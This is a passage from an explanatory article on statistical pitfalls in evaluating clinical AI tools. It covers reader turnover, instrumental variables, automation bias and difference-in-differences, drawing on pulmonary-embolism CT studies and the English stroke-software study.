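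The first period lasted 7.4 years and the second between 2.2 and 5.2 years, depending on the site, so readers had more time to come and go in the first. The average reader was active for 1.7 years in each period. This implies that roughly 70 readers were interpreting CTPA scans in a typical month before the rollout (309 × 1.7 / 7.4) and roughly 60 after it (187 × 1.7 / 5.2).

Turnover matters more than the decline in numbers, because it means a simple before-and-after comparison is largely between different people. The study has 389 readers in all, so only 309 + 187 − 389 = 107 worked in both periods. Another 202 worked only in the earlier period, and 80 only in the AI period.

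The average experience also gives every reader equal weight, regardless of how many scans they read. Among AI-period readers with a known graduation year, those in their first five years made up 27% of the readers but read 4% of the scans. An average weighted by scans would better reflect the reader's experience for a typical report.

The number of scans per reader per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI may have made readers more productive, but they also mention changes in the workforce and in the total number of scans. The growth in total scans is probably the main reason, because the number of readers stayed about the same and each had to read more. The sites performed about 300 scans a month in 2013, 900 by 2020 and 1,200 to 1,600 by the end of 2022, so this growth began years before the tool arrived.

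Ten CTPA scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's job, taking two and a half hours at about 15 minutes each. Readers could have doubled that number by reading slightly fewer scans of other kinds, which the study doesn't cover.

### Comparing each reader with themselves

Researchers can remove the effect of a changing workforce by estimating how each reader's own results changed. The usual regression is

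outcome = reader effect + site-by-time effect + b × AI available + patient covariates + error.

- The outcome is a result for one scan, such as death within 30 days.
- The reader effect is a separate constant for each signing reader. It absorbs whatever stays the same about that person, such as their training and usual caution.
- The site-by-time effect absorbs differences between hospitals, between day and night, and between months.
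- "AI available" is 1 if the site had the tool on the date of the scan and 0 if it did not, so b is the estimated effect of having the tool.
- The patient covariates are facts from before the scan, such as age and earlier illnesses.
- The error is everything else that influences the outcome.

In the opening example, each experienced reader misses 4% of emboli in both periods and each novice misses 8%. The reader effects absorb these rates, so b is correctly zero.

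A workable site-by-time effect gives each site its own constants for the hour and the day of the week, while all sites share one constant per calendar month. If each site had its own constant for every month, the regression could not estimate b, because in most months a site has the tool for all its scans or for none. With shared monthly constants, the estimate depends on sites having adopted the tool at different dates.

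Only data from the 107 readers who worked both with and without the tool show how a reader's results changed. Some of them may have done both in the same month. The reader counts for the eight sites add up to 777, but there were only 388 different readers, so each worked at about two sites on average. In early 2020, a radiologist could have read one scan with AI at a large hospital and another without it at a smaller one. Comparing a reader's results within the same month is especially useful because the reader's experience is the same with and without the tool.

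A reader effect does not adjust for changes in a reader's skill over time. A novice who missed 8% of emboli in 2018 may miss 5% in 2022 after four years of practice. If the tool was introduced in between, its estimated effect may include this improvement. Adding years of experience to the regression helps only partly, because every reader gains one year of experience per calendar year, which makes steady improvement with practice indistinguishable from a general trend. The data can still show whether early-career readers improve faster than senior ones, and researchers can adjust for this difference by grouping experience into bands.

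The estimate also describes only the readers who stayed. If those who found the tool least helpful were more likely to leave, b will be too favourable for the department as a whole.

### Clustered errors and readers with few scans

Results for the same reader tend to resemble each other, so 500 scans by one radiologist provide less information than 500 by different radiologists. Clustered standard errors allow for this. When researchers compare groups of readers, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by about

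1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of scans per reader and ρ is the correlation between two results for the same reader. With 500 scans each and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is six times as large and the standard error 2.4 times as large.

Researchers estimating the tool's effect should cluster standard errors by site, not just by reader, because whole sites adopted the tool. However, the usual formula for these errors is unreliable with only eight sites. The three largest sites also adopted the tool within two weeks of each other, so they provide little independent evidence about timing.

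Diagnosis rates are also unreliable for readers with very few scans. In the AI period, the less busy half of the embolism study's 169 readers read 3.6% of the linked scans. If 10% of scans show an embolism, a reader with seven scans has a 48% chance of seeing none. That reader's diagnosis rate would then be 0%, while a single embolism would make it 14%.

If researchers average the readers' diagnosis rates, these extreme rates count as much as the reliable ones. Before the rollout, at least a quarter of the readers had diagnosed no embolism in any of their scans, probably because they had read few. The average of the readers' rates rose from 10.45% before the rollout to 12.05% after it, which makes it look as if AI led to many more diagnoses. Giving each scan equal weight avoids this distortion, and the rate then rises only from 10.11% to 10.25%.

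### When scans reach readers as if at random

A reader effect measures skill only if readers have similar patients. If colleagues pass their most difficult scans to a chest specialist, that specialist may miss more clots than they do despite being better at finding them. Quasi-random assignment solves this problem because, at a given place and time, who reads a scan is a matter of chance, for example when each scan goes to whichever reader is free.

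*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) used this kind of assignment to study how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. The study covered 4.7 million chest X-rays taken in emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration from 1999 to 2015 and read by 3,199 radiologists. The researchers excluded radiologists with fewer than 100 X-rays to avoid unreliable rates.

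An X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call. The researchers therefore adjusted for the hour, the day of the week and the month at each station, a local unit that usually has one main hospital. They included a separate constant for each station in each month. These constants work in their study because it compares radiologists with each other, but in a study of an AI rollout they would make it impossible to estimate b.

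They tested whether assignment was close to random in two steps.

1. For each patient, they calculated how often the assigned radiologist diagnosed pneumonia in other patients. Leaving out the patient's own X-ray prevents that patient's diagnosis from influencing the rate.
2. They checked whether 77 characteristics of the patient and the order, such as age, temperature and earlier illnesses, predicted the radiologist's rate after the adjustment for place and time. Under random assignment, they should not.

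The characteristics strongly predicted whether the patient had a pneumonia diagnosis, with an F-statistic of 608. This statistic is about 1 when the characteristics have no predictive value. For the radiologist's rate it was 2.28, which is small but too large to be chance in a dataset of this size, so assignment was not perfectly random. At some stations, certain radiologists read X-rays only when the regular ones were unavailable. When the researchers repeated the analysis at the 44 of 104 stations where patients' ages did not differ detectably between radiologists, the statistic for the radiologist's rate fell to 1.40.

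A test like this can't rule out differences in unrecorded factors, such as how ill a patient looked. Statistical significance also depends on sample size, so a trivial imbalance can be significant in a huge dataset and a serious one can go undetected in a small dataset. Calculating how much the imbalance could change the outcome is more useful.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected their patient variables partly for this test, but their published results don't include it. They expect assignment to be closest to random in the emergency department. A study of AI should run the test separately for the periods before and after the rollout, because moving a scan up the queue can change who reads it. In either period, assignment would not be random if radiologists picked quick scans from the list.

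### Readers who diagnose more and miss more

If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more pneumonia would miss less of it. They would call more of the doubtful X-rays positive, and some of those patients would have pneumonia. For every 100 extra diagnoses, the number of missed cases should fall by between 0 and 100.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They counted a case as missed if a patient had no pneumonia diagnosis at first but had one within the next ten days. For every 100 extra diagnoses a radiologist made, there were 29 more missed cases, with a standard error of 3. At the 44 stations with better balance, there were 34 more.

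Differences between patients are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers adjusted for all 77 characteristics. Without the adjustment, these characteristics would have produced an apparent rise of about 10 missed cases per 100 extra diagnoses across all stations, and only 2 at the 44 stations. Missed cases are harder to measure because a patient may go to a hospital outside the veterans' system, but the main findings were similar when the researchers included only patients who relied heavily on it.

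The likely explanation is that less skilled radiologists are less sure what an X-ray shows. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics, so they call more doubtful X-rays positive. They still overlook cases that a better reader would find. In a model that Chan and colleagues fitted to the data, radiologists treat a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in misses.

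Older radiologists and those who specialised more in chest X-rays tended to be more skilled. The rise in experience at the embolism sites is therefore a plausible source of bias, although reading a chest X-ray and finding a clot on a CT scan are different tasks.

A stable diagnosis rate is weak evidence of whether AI helps. If a tool leads readers to find ten clots they would have missed and to avoid ten false alarms, the diagnosis rate doesn't change, but twenty patients get more accurate reports. The nearly constant rate in the embolism study is consistent with such a tool, but also with one that changes nothing.

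### Reader identity as an instrument

Researchers often use differences between decision-makers to estimate a treatment's effect. They treat the assigned radiologist as an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing a patient's chance of treatment and is otherwise unrelated to it. If similar patients are assigned by chance to a radiologist who diagnoses often or to one who diagnoses rarely, a difference in outcomes should come from the extra diagnoses and the treatment that follows.

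Suppose radiologist A diagnoses pneumonia in 12% of patients and misses it in 2.0%. Radiologist B diagnoses it in 9% and misses it in 1.1%. The instrumental estimate divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in diagnoses:

(2.0 − 1.1) / (12 − 9) = 0.3.

According to this estimate, diagnosing a patient with pneumonia raises that patient's risk of being a missed case by 30 percentage points. This is impossible, because a diagnosed patient isn't a missed case. The calculation gives nearly the same answer as the real data from the veterans' hospitals.

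The method fails because it assumes monotonicity, meaning that A would diagnose every patient B would, plus some others. If A is less skilled, A also misses some patients whom B would have caught. The usual checks for monotonicity didn't reveal this problem in Chan and colleagues' data. They test whether radiologists who diagnose more patients overall also diagnose more within each group, such as older patients. They can't detect radiologists who diagnose more older patients but choose the wrong ones.

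Imperfect randomisation can add another error. Across all stations, the instrumental-variable estimate also implied that diagnosing and treating pneumonia increased deaths. At the 44 stations with better balance, the estimate changed direction and was no longer statistically significant.

The same problem arises with pulmonary embolism. To find out whether treating small clots saves lives, a researcher might compare patients whose readers report many clots with patients whose readers report few. If the readers who report many also miss dangerous clots more often, treatment will look less useful than it is. Readers can also affect survival in ways other than diagnosing clots, for instance by reporting sooner or by noticing heart strain on the same scan.

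### A habit of using AI

Using a radiologist's habit of consulting AI as the instrument may not separate the tool's effect from the radiologist's skill. Some radiologists look at the AI's output for most scans and others rarely do. Even though patients are assigned to radiologists by chance, those who like using AI may also differ in skill or care.

Suppose that AI has no effect, that frequent users miss 4% of emboli and that infrequent users miss 8%. Frequent users consult the AI on 80% of scans and infrequent users on 20%. The instrumental estimate is

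(4 − 8) / (0.80 − 0.20) = −6.7.

The AI appears to prevent 6.7 misses per 100 emboli, but the whole difference in misses between the two groups comes from the readers. The estimate is larger than that four-point difference because the method assumes that a 60-point difference in AI use caused it.

Monotonicity is doubtful here as well. One radiologist may use AI to get through easy scans quickly, as some did in the German mammography study, while another saves it for difficult ones. The radiologist who uses AI more often would then skip it on some scans where the other would use it.

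A better instrument changes AI use for reasons unrelated to the reader. An outage of the AI server could work as one if the rest of the imaging system keeps running and staff don't change how they assign scans. A hospital could also hide the AI's output on randomly chosen days. If researchers have only differences in readers' habits to work with, they can at least compare each reader's results before and after the rollout. This removes differences in skill that stay constant over time, though the readers who use the AI most may also have been improving fastest.

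### Whether experience changes the benefit

The tool's effect can also depend on the reader's experience (effect modification). Suppose AI reduces missed emboli from 8% to 5% for novices and from 4% to 3% for experienced readers. A department where novices read 60% of the scans would miss 2.2 fewer emboli per 100, and one where they read 30% would miss 1.6 fewer. Researchers can test whether the effect varies with experience by adding a term to the regression that multiplies AI availability by experience. They should use each reader's experience at the adoption date, so that the value doesn't grow during the study.

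*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on this question, gives little support to a simple rule that AI helps novices most. In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without AI predictions. Accuracy was measured against the average opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their assessments closer to it but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they gave a disease a very low probability and reduced it when they gave an intermediate one.

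In an earlier analysis of 140 of these radiologists, neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit. Accuracy without AI was not a reliable predictor either.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the data on all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration. A well-calibrated radiologist who is 90% confident on average is right about 90% of the time. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose accuracy without AI was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more from using it. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 percentage points more. When Martin left calibration out of the analysis, the association between accuracy and the gain was about half as large and just short of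 statistical significance (p = 0.052).

This makes sense if a reader needs both room to improve and to know when to accept help. The evidence is tentative, because the link with calibration was not significant in several alternative analyses. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, neither trait clearly predicted the gain.

Researchers have to account for regression to the mean when they compare a tool's benefit across readers of different skill. A radiologist who normally misses 5 emboli in 100 may miss 9 in one year through bad luck. The next year, the expected number is 5 again. If the tool arrived in between, the hospital may wrongly conclude that AI helped its weakest readers most. Martin reduces this error by measuring each radiologist's skill on different cases from those used to measure the gain. A hospital could do something similar by measuring skill in one year and using a different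 year as the baseline for the gain.

The embolism rollout shows how experience relates to accepting the AI's flags, which is not the same as benefiting from them.

| Years since medical school | Readers | Scans | Flags accepted, average across readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 39 | 2,069 | 83.4% |
| 6–10 | 37 | 14,654 | 87.2% |
| 11–20 | 33 | 17,662 | 85.1% |
| 21 or more | 37 | 15,504 | 80.6% |

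The share of flags that readers accept shows no clear trend with experience, but the data can't exclude one. The estimated change is −0.18 percentage points per year of experience. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to +0.12, so the acceptance rate of a reader with 20 more years of experience might be 10 percentage points lower or 2 points higher.

### How widely readers differed

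Readers varied widely in how often they rejected flags. The reader at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% of flags in the first year of the rollout, 30% by the second and about 50% by the fifth. The median reader's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the most sceptical readers may first have deferred too much to the AI and then become more independent.

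Chance could produce much of this pattern even if readers did not differ, because most had few flags. Readers outside the busiest quarter averaged only about 11 each over the entire AI period. If every reader had a 16% chance of rejecting each flag and received three flags in a year, 59% would reject none by chance and 7% would reject at least two. The median rejection rate would be zero and the 95th percentile would be 67%.

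Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling unreliable rates towards the average. A reader's adjusted rate is

w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate, with w = σ² / [σ² + p(1 − p)/n].

Here σ is the true spread between readers, p is the average rate and n is the reader's number of flags. If p is 16% and σ is 5 percentage points, a reader who rejected 5 of 10 flags has an adjusted rate of 21%. A reader who rejected 200 of 400 has an adjusted rate of 46% and is the only one of the two who is clearly unusual.

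Female readers rejected 11.6% of flags on average and male readers 18.0% (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence of a real difference because the study compared several groups and many readers had few flags.

### Why readers stopped rejecting flags

The share of flags that readers rejected fell from 30% to about 12% by the second year and then stayed roughly level. The fall was similar in emergency scans alone, so the growing share of emergency patients doesn't explain it. A change in readers or sites could still explain part of the fall, since the published average gives small and large hospitals equal weight. Following the same readers over time would show how much their rejection rates changed.

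If the same readers did accept more flags, they may have been correcting an earlier mistake. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a person combines two sources of evidence with a formula:

log(final odds) = u × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + v × log(odds from the reader's own assessment).

A reader who weighs the AI's output and their own judgement correctly has u = v = 1. Automation neglect means giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own judgement (u < v), and automation bias means giving it too much (u > v). Suppose a reader thinks that a patient has a 20% chance of a clot (odds of 1 to 4) and that the AI is eight times as likely to flag a patient with a clot as one without. The correct final odds are 8 to 4, or a 67% chance. If the reader gives the AI half its proper weight (u = 0.5 and v = 1), they will estimate the chance at only 41% and may reject a flag that is probably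 right.

The radiologists in the experiment showed automation neglect, meaning they gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two predictions as independent, although both came from the same X-ray, so they could count the same suspicious shadow twice. The experiment shows how radiologists use a tool that is new to them. If readers in the embolism rollout started the same way, accepting more flags could have made them more accurate, at least until they began accepting flags without checking them.

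The fall in rejections is the same under both explanations. Imagine 100 flags, of which 85 are correct and 15 are false.

| Flags rejected | First year | Second year, if readers learned | Second year, if readers over-relied on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags (85) | 18 | 1 | 7 |
| False flags (15) | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| All flags (100) | 30 | 12 | 12 |

Readers who learned now treat 84 of the 85 patients with a clot and still reject most false flags. Readers who over-relied also treat more patients with a clot than before, but they accept 10 false flags instead of 3. A software update that removed most false flags could also lower the rejection rate, even if the readers hadn't changed.

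To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need:

- blinded expert reviews of accepted and rejected flags from every year
- predictions from one fixed version of the software for scans from all years, to separate changes in the tool from changes in the readers
- a random sample of scans that the AI called negative, to see whether readers became worse at finding the clots it missed
- readers' own conclusions on some scans before they saw the AI's prediction, to see whether their unaided skill changed.

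The flags that readers accepted are the most important to review, because they will include the false alarms that readers have stopped questioning. To measure readers' unaided skill, the hospital could hide the tool's prediction on a random sample of scans until the reader has recorded a first conclusion.

The existing data offer weak evidence that readers did not start to trust the AI blindly. They diagnosed an embolism in 2–3% of the scans that the AI called negative, and this share hardly changed over the years, although blind trust should have lowered it. However, errors in labelling the reports could account for many of these cases and hide a fall.

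Busy readers did not accept more flags: the busiest quarter accepted 83.7% on average and the least busy quarter 84.1%. If readers learned by seeing many flags and finding out which were right, the busiest should have accepted more. The similar rates count somewhat against learning from individual practice, but the least busy quarter had too few flags for a reliable rate. Readers may also have learned from colleagues, or joined after the department had become used to the tool.

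## Comparing hospitals before and after they adopt the tool

The simplest way to study a rollout is to compare patients scanned before a hospital adopts the tool with patients scanned afterwards. In the American embolism study, this comparison makes the tool look harmful.

| Deaths after a patient's first scan | Before AI | With AI | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
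| Within 30 days | 4.34% | 5.13% | +0.79 | 0.50 to 1.08 |
| Within 90 days | 7.05% | 7.73% | +0.67 | 0.32 to 1.02 |
| Within one year | 11.71% | 11.84% | +0.14 | −0.29 to 0.57 |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged. That fits the one-year figure, but the 30-day rise is five times its standard error and amounts to about 330 extra deaths among the 42,028 patients in the AI period. The one-year figure may also be too low. The data end in August 2024, so patients first scanned in the final twelve months had less than a year of follow-up, and the researchers may have counted them as survivors.

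Emergency departments supplied 56% of scans before the rollout and 75% after it. This change in the mix of patients could explain the whole rise in mortality only if 30-day mortality were about 4.3 percentage points higher among emergency patients than among the others (for example, 6.2% against 1.9%). That is unlikely, because the others include people already in hospital with a serious illness, and the change may even have lowered mortality.

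COVID-19 is a more plausible cause. The three largest sites adopted the tool about six months before the pandemic reached the United States, so all of their COVID-19 cases fall in the AI period. If 7% of patients in that period had COVID-19 and 15% of those died, that alone would raise mortality by about 0.75 percentage points.

Other before-and-after studies have the same problem. At the University of Chicago, where Thompson and colleagues measured turnaround, the AI period began around December 2019. The share of CTPA scans that showed an embolism then rose from 13.3% to 16.2%. The rise could be due to the tool or to COVID-19, which can cause blood clots.

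Researchers can remove seasonal differences by comparing the same months before and after a hospital adopts the tool. The Dublin study *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* did this, comparing September to December 2022 with the same months of 2023. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* instead compared X-rays from early November with X-rays from early February, when icy pavements may cause different fractures. Matching the months does not account for changes from one year to the next, so researchers also need to compare patients treated without the tool in the same years.

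Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use their eight sites' different adoption dates in this way to estimate effects on deaths, complications, treatment and hospital stays. Those estimates do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Stroke treatment in England

Difference-in-differences takes the change at hospitals that adopted a tool and subtracts the change at hospitals that did not. The largest example in medical imaging is *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues. It covers 452,952 patients at all 107 English hospitals that admitted people with acute stroke between 2019 and 2023.

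Some strokes happen when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. A specialist can remove the clot through a thin tube, a procedure called thrombectomy, but only some hospitals offer it. Nearly three-quarters of patients first arrive at a local hospital, where somebody has to recognise the blockage on a scan and arrange a transfer. Brainomix 360 Stroke, the software in the study, checks scans for blocked arteries and early brain damage, and lets the two hospitals share images.

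Twenty-six evaluation hospitals introduced the software. The researchers compared 14 months before any of them had it with 14 months when all of them did, leaving out the rollout and the first part of the pandemic.

| Share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% | +2.3 | 2.00 |
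| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | +1.0 | 1.63 |

The estimated effect is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3 percentage points. As a ratio, it is 2.00 / 1.63 = 1.23, or 23% more thrombectomies than expected. Nagaratnam and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.08 to 1.43. The odds are the number of treated patients divided by the number of untreated patients, so for a rare treatment the odds ratio is close to the simple ratio.

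The method doesn't need the two groups of hospitals to be alike. It needs parallel trends, meaning that without the tool the evaluation hospitals would have changed as much as the others did. With Y(0) for the outcome without the tool, the assumption is

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | adopters] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | others].

"As much" can mean the same number of percentage points or the same percentage increase, and these give different estimates when the groups start at different rates. If the thrombectomy rate at the evaluation hospitals had risen by one point without the tool, as it did at the other hospitals, it would have reached 3.3%, and the tool would account for about 210 of their 751 procedures in the later period. If it had grown by the same 63% as at the other hospitals, it would have reached about 3.7%, and the tool would account for about 140. We can't tell from the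 data which assumption is right.

Researchers usually check whether the groups had similar trends before adoption. The study plots monthly rates, but its main text reports no formal test. With only about 27 thrombectomies a month at the evaluation hospitals before the rollout, such a test could miss a substantial difference in trend. Even if the trends were similar before adoption, they might have diverged later without the tool. Doctors were extending thrombectomy to more patients in these years, and regions with well-staffed specialist centres may have done so faster. The evaluation hospitals weren't chosen at random, and they belong to just four regional networks.

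The published confidence interval is probably too narrow. It can be reproduced exactly from the numbers of treated and untreated patients in the four cells of the table, so it seems to ignore the clustering of patients within hospitals. If accounting for clustering made the standard error just over one and a half times as large, the interval would include the value for no effect.

### Comparison hospitals that also used AI

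Of the 81 comparison hospitals, 5 (6%) were using Brainomix or a similar product by the end of the first period and 56 (69%) by the end of the second, although NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* describes the comparison hospitals as "not using the technology". The study therefore compares a rise in adoption from 0 to 100% with a rise from 6% to 69%.

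If the software helps, its use at comparison hospitals makes the estimate too small. Suppose that it adds the same number of points, d, at every hospital, and that everything else adds t. Then

t + d = 2.3 and t + 0.63d = 1.0,

so d is 3.5 and t is −1.2. The software would have added more than the entire rise, and thrombectomy would have become much rarer without it. This is hard to believe when doctors were treating more kinds of patient. The same reasoning with ratios gives a less strange answer, in which the software multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and everything else by 1.15.

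Either the software helped the evaluation hospitals more than it helped other hospitals, or the evaluation hospitals improved for additional reasons. Nagaratnam and colleagues favour the first explanation, because whole networks adopted the software together. They acknowledge that the evaluation may also have brought better awareness and smoother transfers, whose effects they can't separate from the software's.

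This comparison can't be repeated with later English data. According to NHS England, AI software reached every stroke centre in the country in summer 2024, so there are no longer any centres without it to compare against.

### Patients whose scans went to the software

The study also compares individual patients at the evaluation hospitals after the rollout. Doctors used the software for 15,377 of 28,670 patients (54%). Of these, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the others. After adjustment for age, stroke severity, previous disability, hospital and other factors, the odds ratio for thrombectomy was 1.57 (1.33 to 1.86). Weighting by propensity score reduced it to 1.29 (1.05 to 1.58).

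This comparison has the same weakness as the German mammography study, because doctors could choose when to use the tool. Nagaratnam and colleagues don't know why doctors didn't use it for nearly half the patients, but suggest that at some hospitals somebody had to send the scan to the software by hand. A doctor who suspects a blocked large artery has more reason to send the scan, and that patient is also more likely to need a thrombectomy. Patients in the AI group did have more severe strokes and less disability before the stroke, both of which make the procedure more likely. The analysis adjusts for these two factors but not for the doctor's suspicion.

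The results for thrombolysis, which uses drugs to dissolve clots, show how misleading the patient-level comparison can be. Doctors gave it to 17.7% of patients whose scans went through the AI software and 9.0% of those whose scans did not, an adjusted odds ratio of 1.99. If the software had caused that difference, only about 9.4% of all these patients would have received thrombolysis without it. But the same hospitals gave it to 15.0% of patients before the software arrived. Their rate then fell to 13.2%, a change that did not differ clearly from the change at other hospitals (odds ratio 0.94, 0.88 to 1.01). The patient-level difference probably arose because doctors sent scans to the software when they were already considering treatment.

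The two approaches give more similar estimates for thrombectomy. The patient-level odds ratios imply that the software added 0.7 to 1.1 points to the hospitals' overall rate, compared with 0.9 to 1.3 points from difference-in-differences. This similarity makes some benefit more credible, though both estimates could be too high, for different reasons.

Evidence on the patients' health is more limited. In-hospital mortality was 10.5% both with and without AI. A slightly higher share of patients in the AI group left hospital with little or no disability (47.1% compared with 45.6%), but that group had also been less disabled before their strokes. Disability scores from the national audit's six-month follow-up were available for only 22.6% of patients.

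Four of the study's authors, including the corresponding author, work for Brainomix and hold share options. A fifth holds share options, and three more, including one of the two lead authors, have consulting agreements with the company. An NHS award paid for the study. A regional health innovation body and clinical investigators did the analysis and, according to the paper, worked independently of the company.

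### When hospitals adopt at different dates

In a staggered rollout, hospitals adopt the tool at different times, and each can serve as a comparison until it does. The usual analysis is a two-way fixed effects regression, which has a constant for each hospital, a constant for each month and a single number for the tool's effect. The regression that compares readers with themselves has the same structure. This kind of regression can give the wrong answer when the effect grows or shrinks after adoption.

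Suppose two hospitals would each miss 8 of every 100 emboli each year without AI. The tool prevents one of those eight misses in its first year at a hospital and four in its second, as readers learn to use it. Hospital A adopts it at the start of year 2 and hospital B at the start of year 3.

| Missed emboli per 100 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Hospital B | 8 | 8 | 7 |

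Between year 1 and year 2, hospital A adopts the tool and hospital B does not. The difference-in-differences estimate is (7 − 8) − (8 − 8) = −1, which is correct.

Hospital B adopts the tool between year 2 and year 3. The regression uses hospital A as the comparison because A had the tool in both years, which gives (7 − 8) − (4 − 7) = +2. B's misses fell by one, but A's fell by three as its readers gained experience, so B appears to have got worse.

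In this example, the tool prevented misses at both hospitals in every year they used it, but the regression gives both comparisons equal weight and reports an effect of +0.5, or one extra miss for every 200 emboli. If the tool had prevented the same number of misses every year, one per 100 emboli, A would have been a fair comparison and the regression would have reported −1.

Newer estimators compare adopters only with hospitals that have not yet adopted the tool. They estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters at each time since adoption, then average these effects with weights the researcher chooses. Here the estimate for hospital A's first year with the tool would be −1. There would be no estimate for year 3, because both hospitals had the tool by then. The larger benefit in A's second year is real in this example, but a researcher could not separate it from a general improvement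 at both hospitals.

In the embolism rollout the effect probably did change, because readers rejected far fewer flags after the first year.

### The eight embolism sites

The adoption dates determine which comparisons are possible. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues number the sites by how many scans they performed.

| Period | Sites with the tool | Sites still without it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 to July 2020 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
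| July to November 2020 | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| November 2020 to July 2021 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5, 8 |
| July 2021 to July 2022 | All except 5 | 5 |
| July 2022 to August 2024 | All | None |

The best comparison is from the earliest period, about ten months when the three largest sites had the tool and the other five did not. Only about the first six months came before the pandemic, and readers were still rejecting many of the tool's flags then. A result from those six months would measure the effect of a new tool that readers did not yet trust.

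The pandemic could also violate the parallel-trends assumption. The three large sites performed 75% of all scans and had between 159 and 252 signing readers each, whereas sites 4, 5 and 6 had about 20. If the large sites took in more of the sickest COVID-19 patients, their mortality would have risen more than at the smaller sites, and the difference would look like harm from the tool.

From November 2020, site 5 provides almost all the comparison data, because site 8 performed only 200 scans in twelve years. Site 5 averaged about 70 scans a month, so a year of its data contains only about 40 deaths within 30 days. A local outbreak or a change of staff at site 5 would distort the estimated effect at every other site.

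After July 2022, every site had the tool. A standard regression would still produce an estimate from the last two years, but only by comparing hospitals that all had the tool. To estimate the long-run effect, researchers could assume that it stops changing after the second year, when the rejection rate levelled off, but they should say that the result depends on this assumption.

Many radiologists worked at more than one site and may also have carried the tool's influence between them. A radiologist who learns from the AI at site 1 to check the small arteries more carefully may do the same at site 4 before that site adopts the tool, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. Researchers can check for this at sites without the tool by comparing radiologists who also worked at a site with it to those who did not.

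### Scoring archived scans

A comparison group can also come from the same hospital. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, which warns staff about patients who may deteriorate. The study compared patients on general medical wards, where staff had the alerts, with patients in specialist units, where they did not. Hospital-wide events, such as a pandemic or a new system for recording deaths, affect both groups.

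For an imaging tool, it is natural to group patients by whether the tool flags their scans. After the rollout, the tool's log records which scans were flagged. For earlier patients, researchers can obtain silent predictions by running the tool on archived scans.

Suppose that 30-day mortality among patients with a flag, or who would have had one, goes from 10.0% before the rollout to 10.2% after it. Among all other patients it goes from 3.7% to 4.5%. Mortality has risen in both groups, but the difference-in-differences is

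(10.2 − 10.0) − (4.5 − 3.7) = −0.6 points,

which suggests that the tool helped the patients it flagged. These figures are invented, but with 10.66% of scans flagged they give overall rates of 4.4% and 5.1%, almost the same as in the embolism study. The recorded rise in deaths is therefore compatible with a tool that saves lives. It is equally compatible with one that does harm, and the study can't tell the two apart because the vendor supplied predictions only for scans after the rollout. Scoring the 54,150 earlier scans would identify roughly 5,800 that the tool would have flagged.

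This design, too, assumes parallel trends, and COVID-19 may have violated that assumption by raising mortality by different amounts in the two groups. It also assumes that the tool doesn't affect patients without a flag. If readers become less careful with unflagged scans and miss more clots, outcomes in the comparison group get worse and the tool looks better than it is.

Kaiser Permanente used this approach for a different kind of alert. Its Advance Alert Monitor predicts which hospital patients are about to deteriorate, and its Northern California hospitals introduced it one after another between 2016 and 2019. Kaiser Permanente (2020) describes a comparison of 15,487 patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the system and 28,462 who would have triggered an alert if the system had been active. TechTarget reports 30-day mortality of 15.8% with the system and 20.4% without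 it, a relative difference of 23%. Kaiser Permanente puts the relative difference at 16%, presumably because the researchers adjusted for differences in how ill the two groups were, even at the same threshold.

A British study of kidney injury, *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, counted alerts before and after one hospital introduced a new response to them, and over the same periods at a second hospital that did not. A review of the alerts found that the share corresponding to an episode of kidney injury barely changed, going from 40% to 41% at the first hospital and from 58% to 57% at the second. Researchers with archived scans could similarly check whether the tool's flags kept the same meaning by having experts review a sample from each period.

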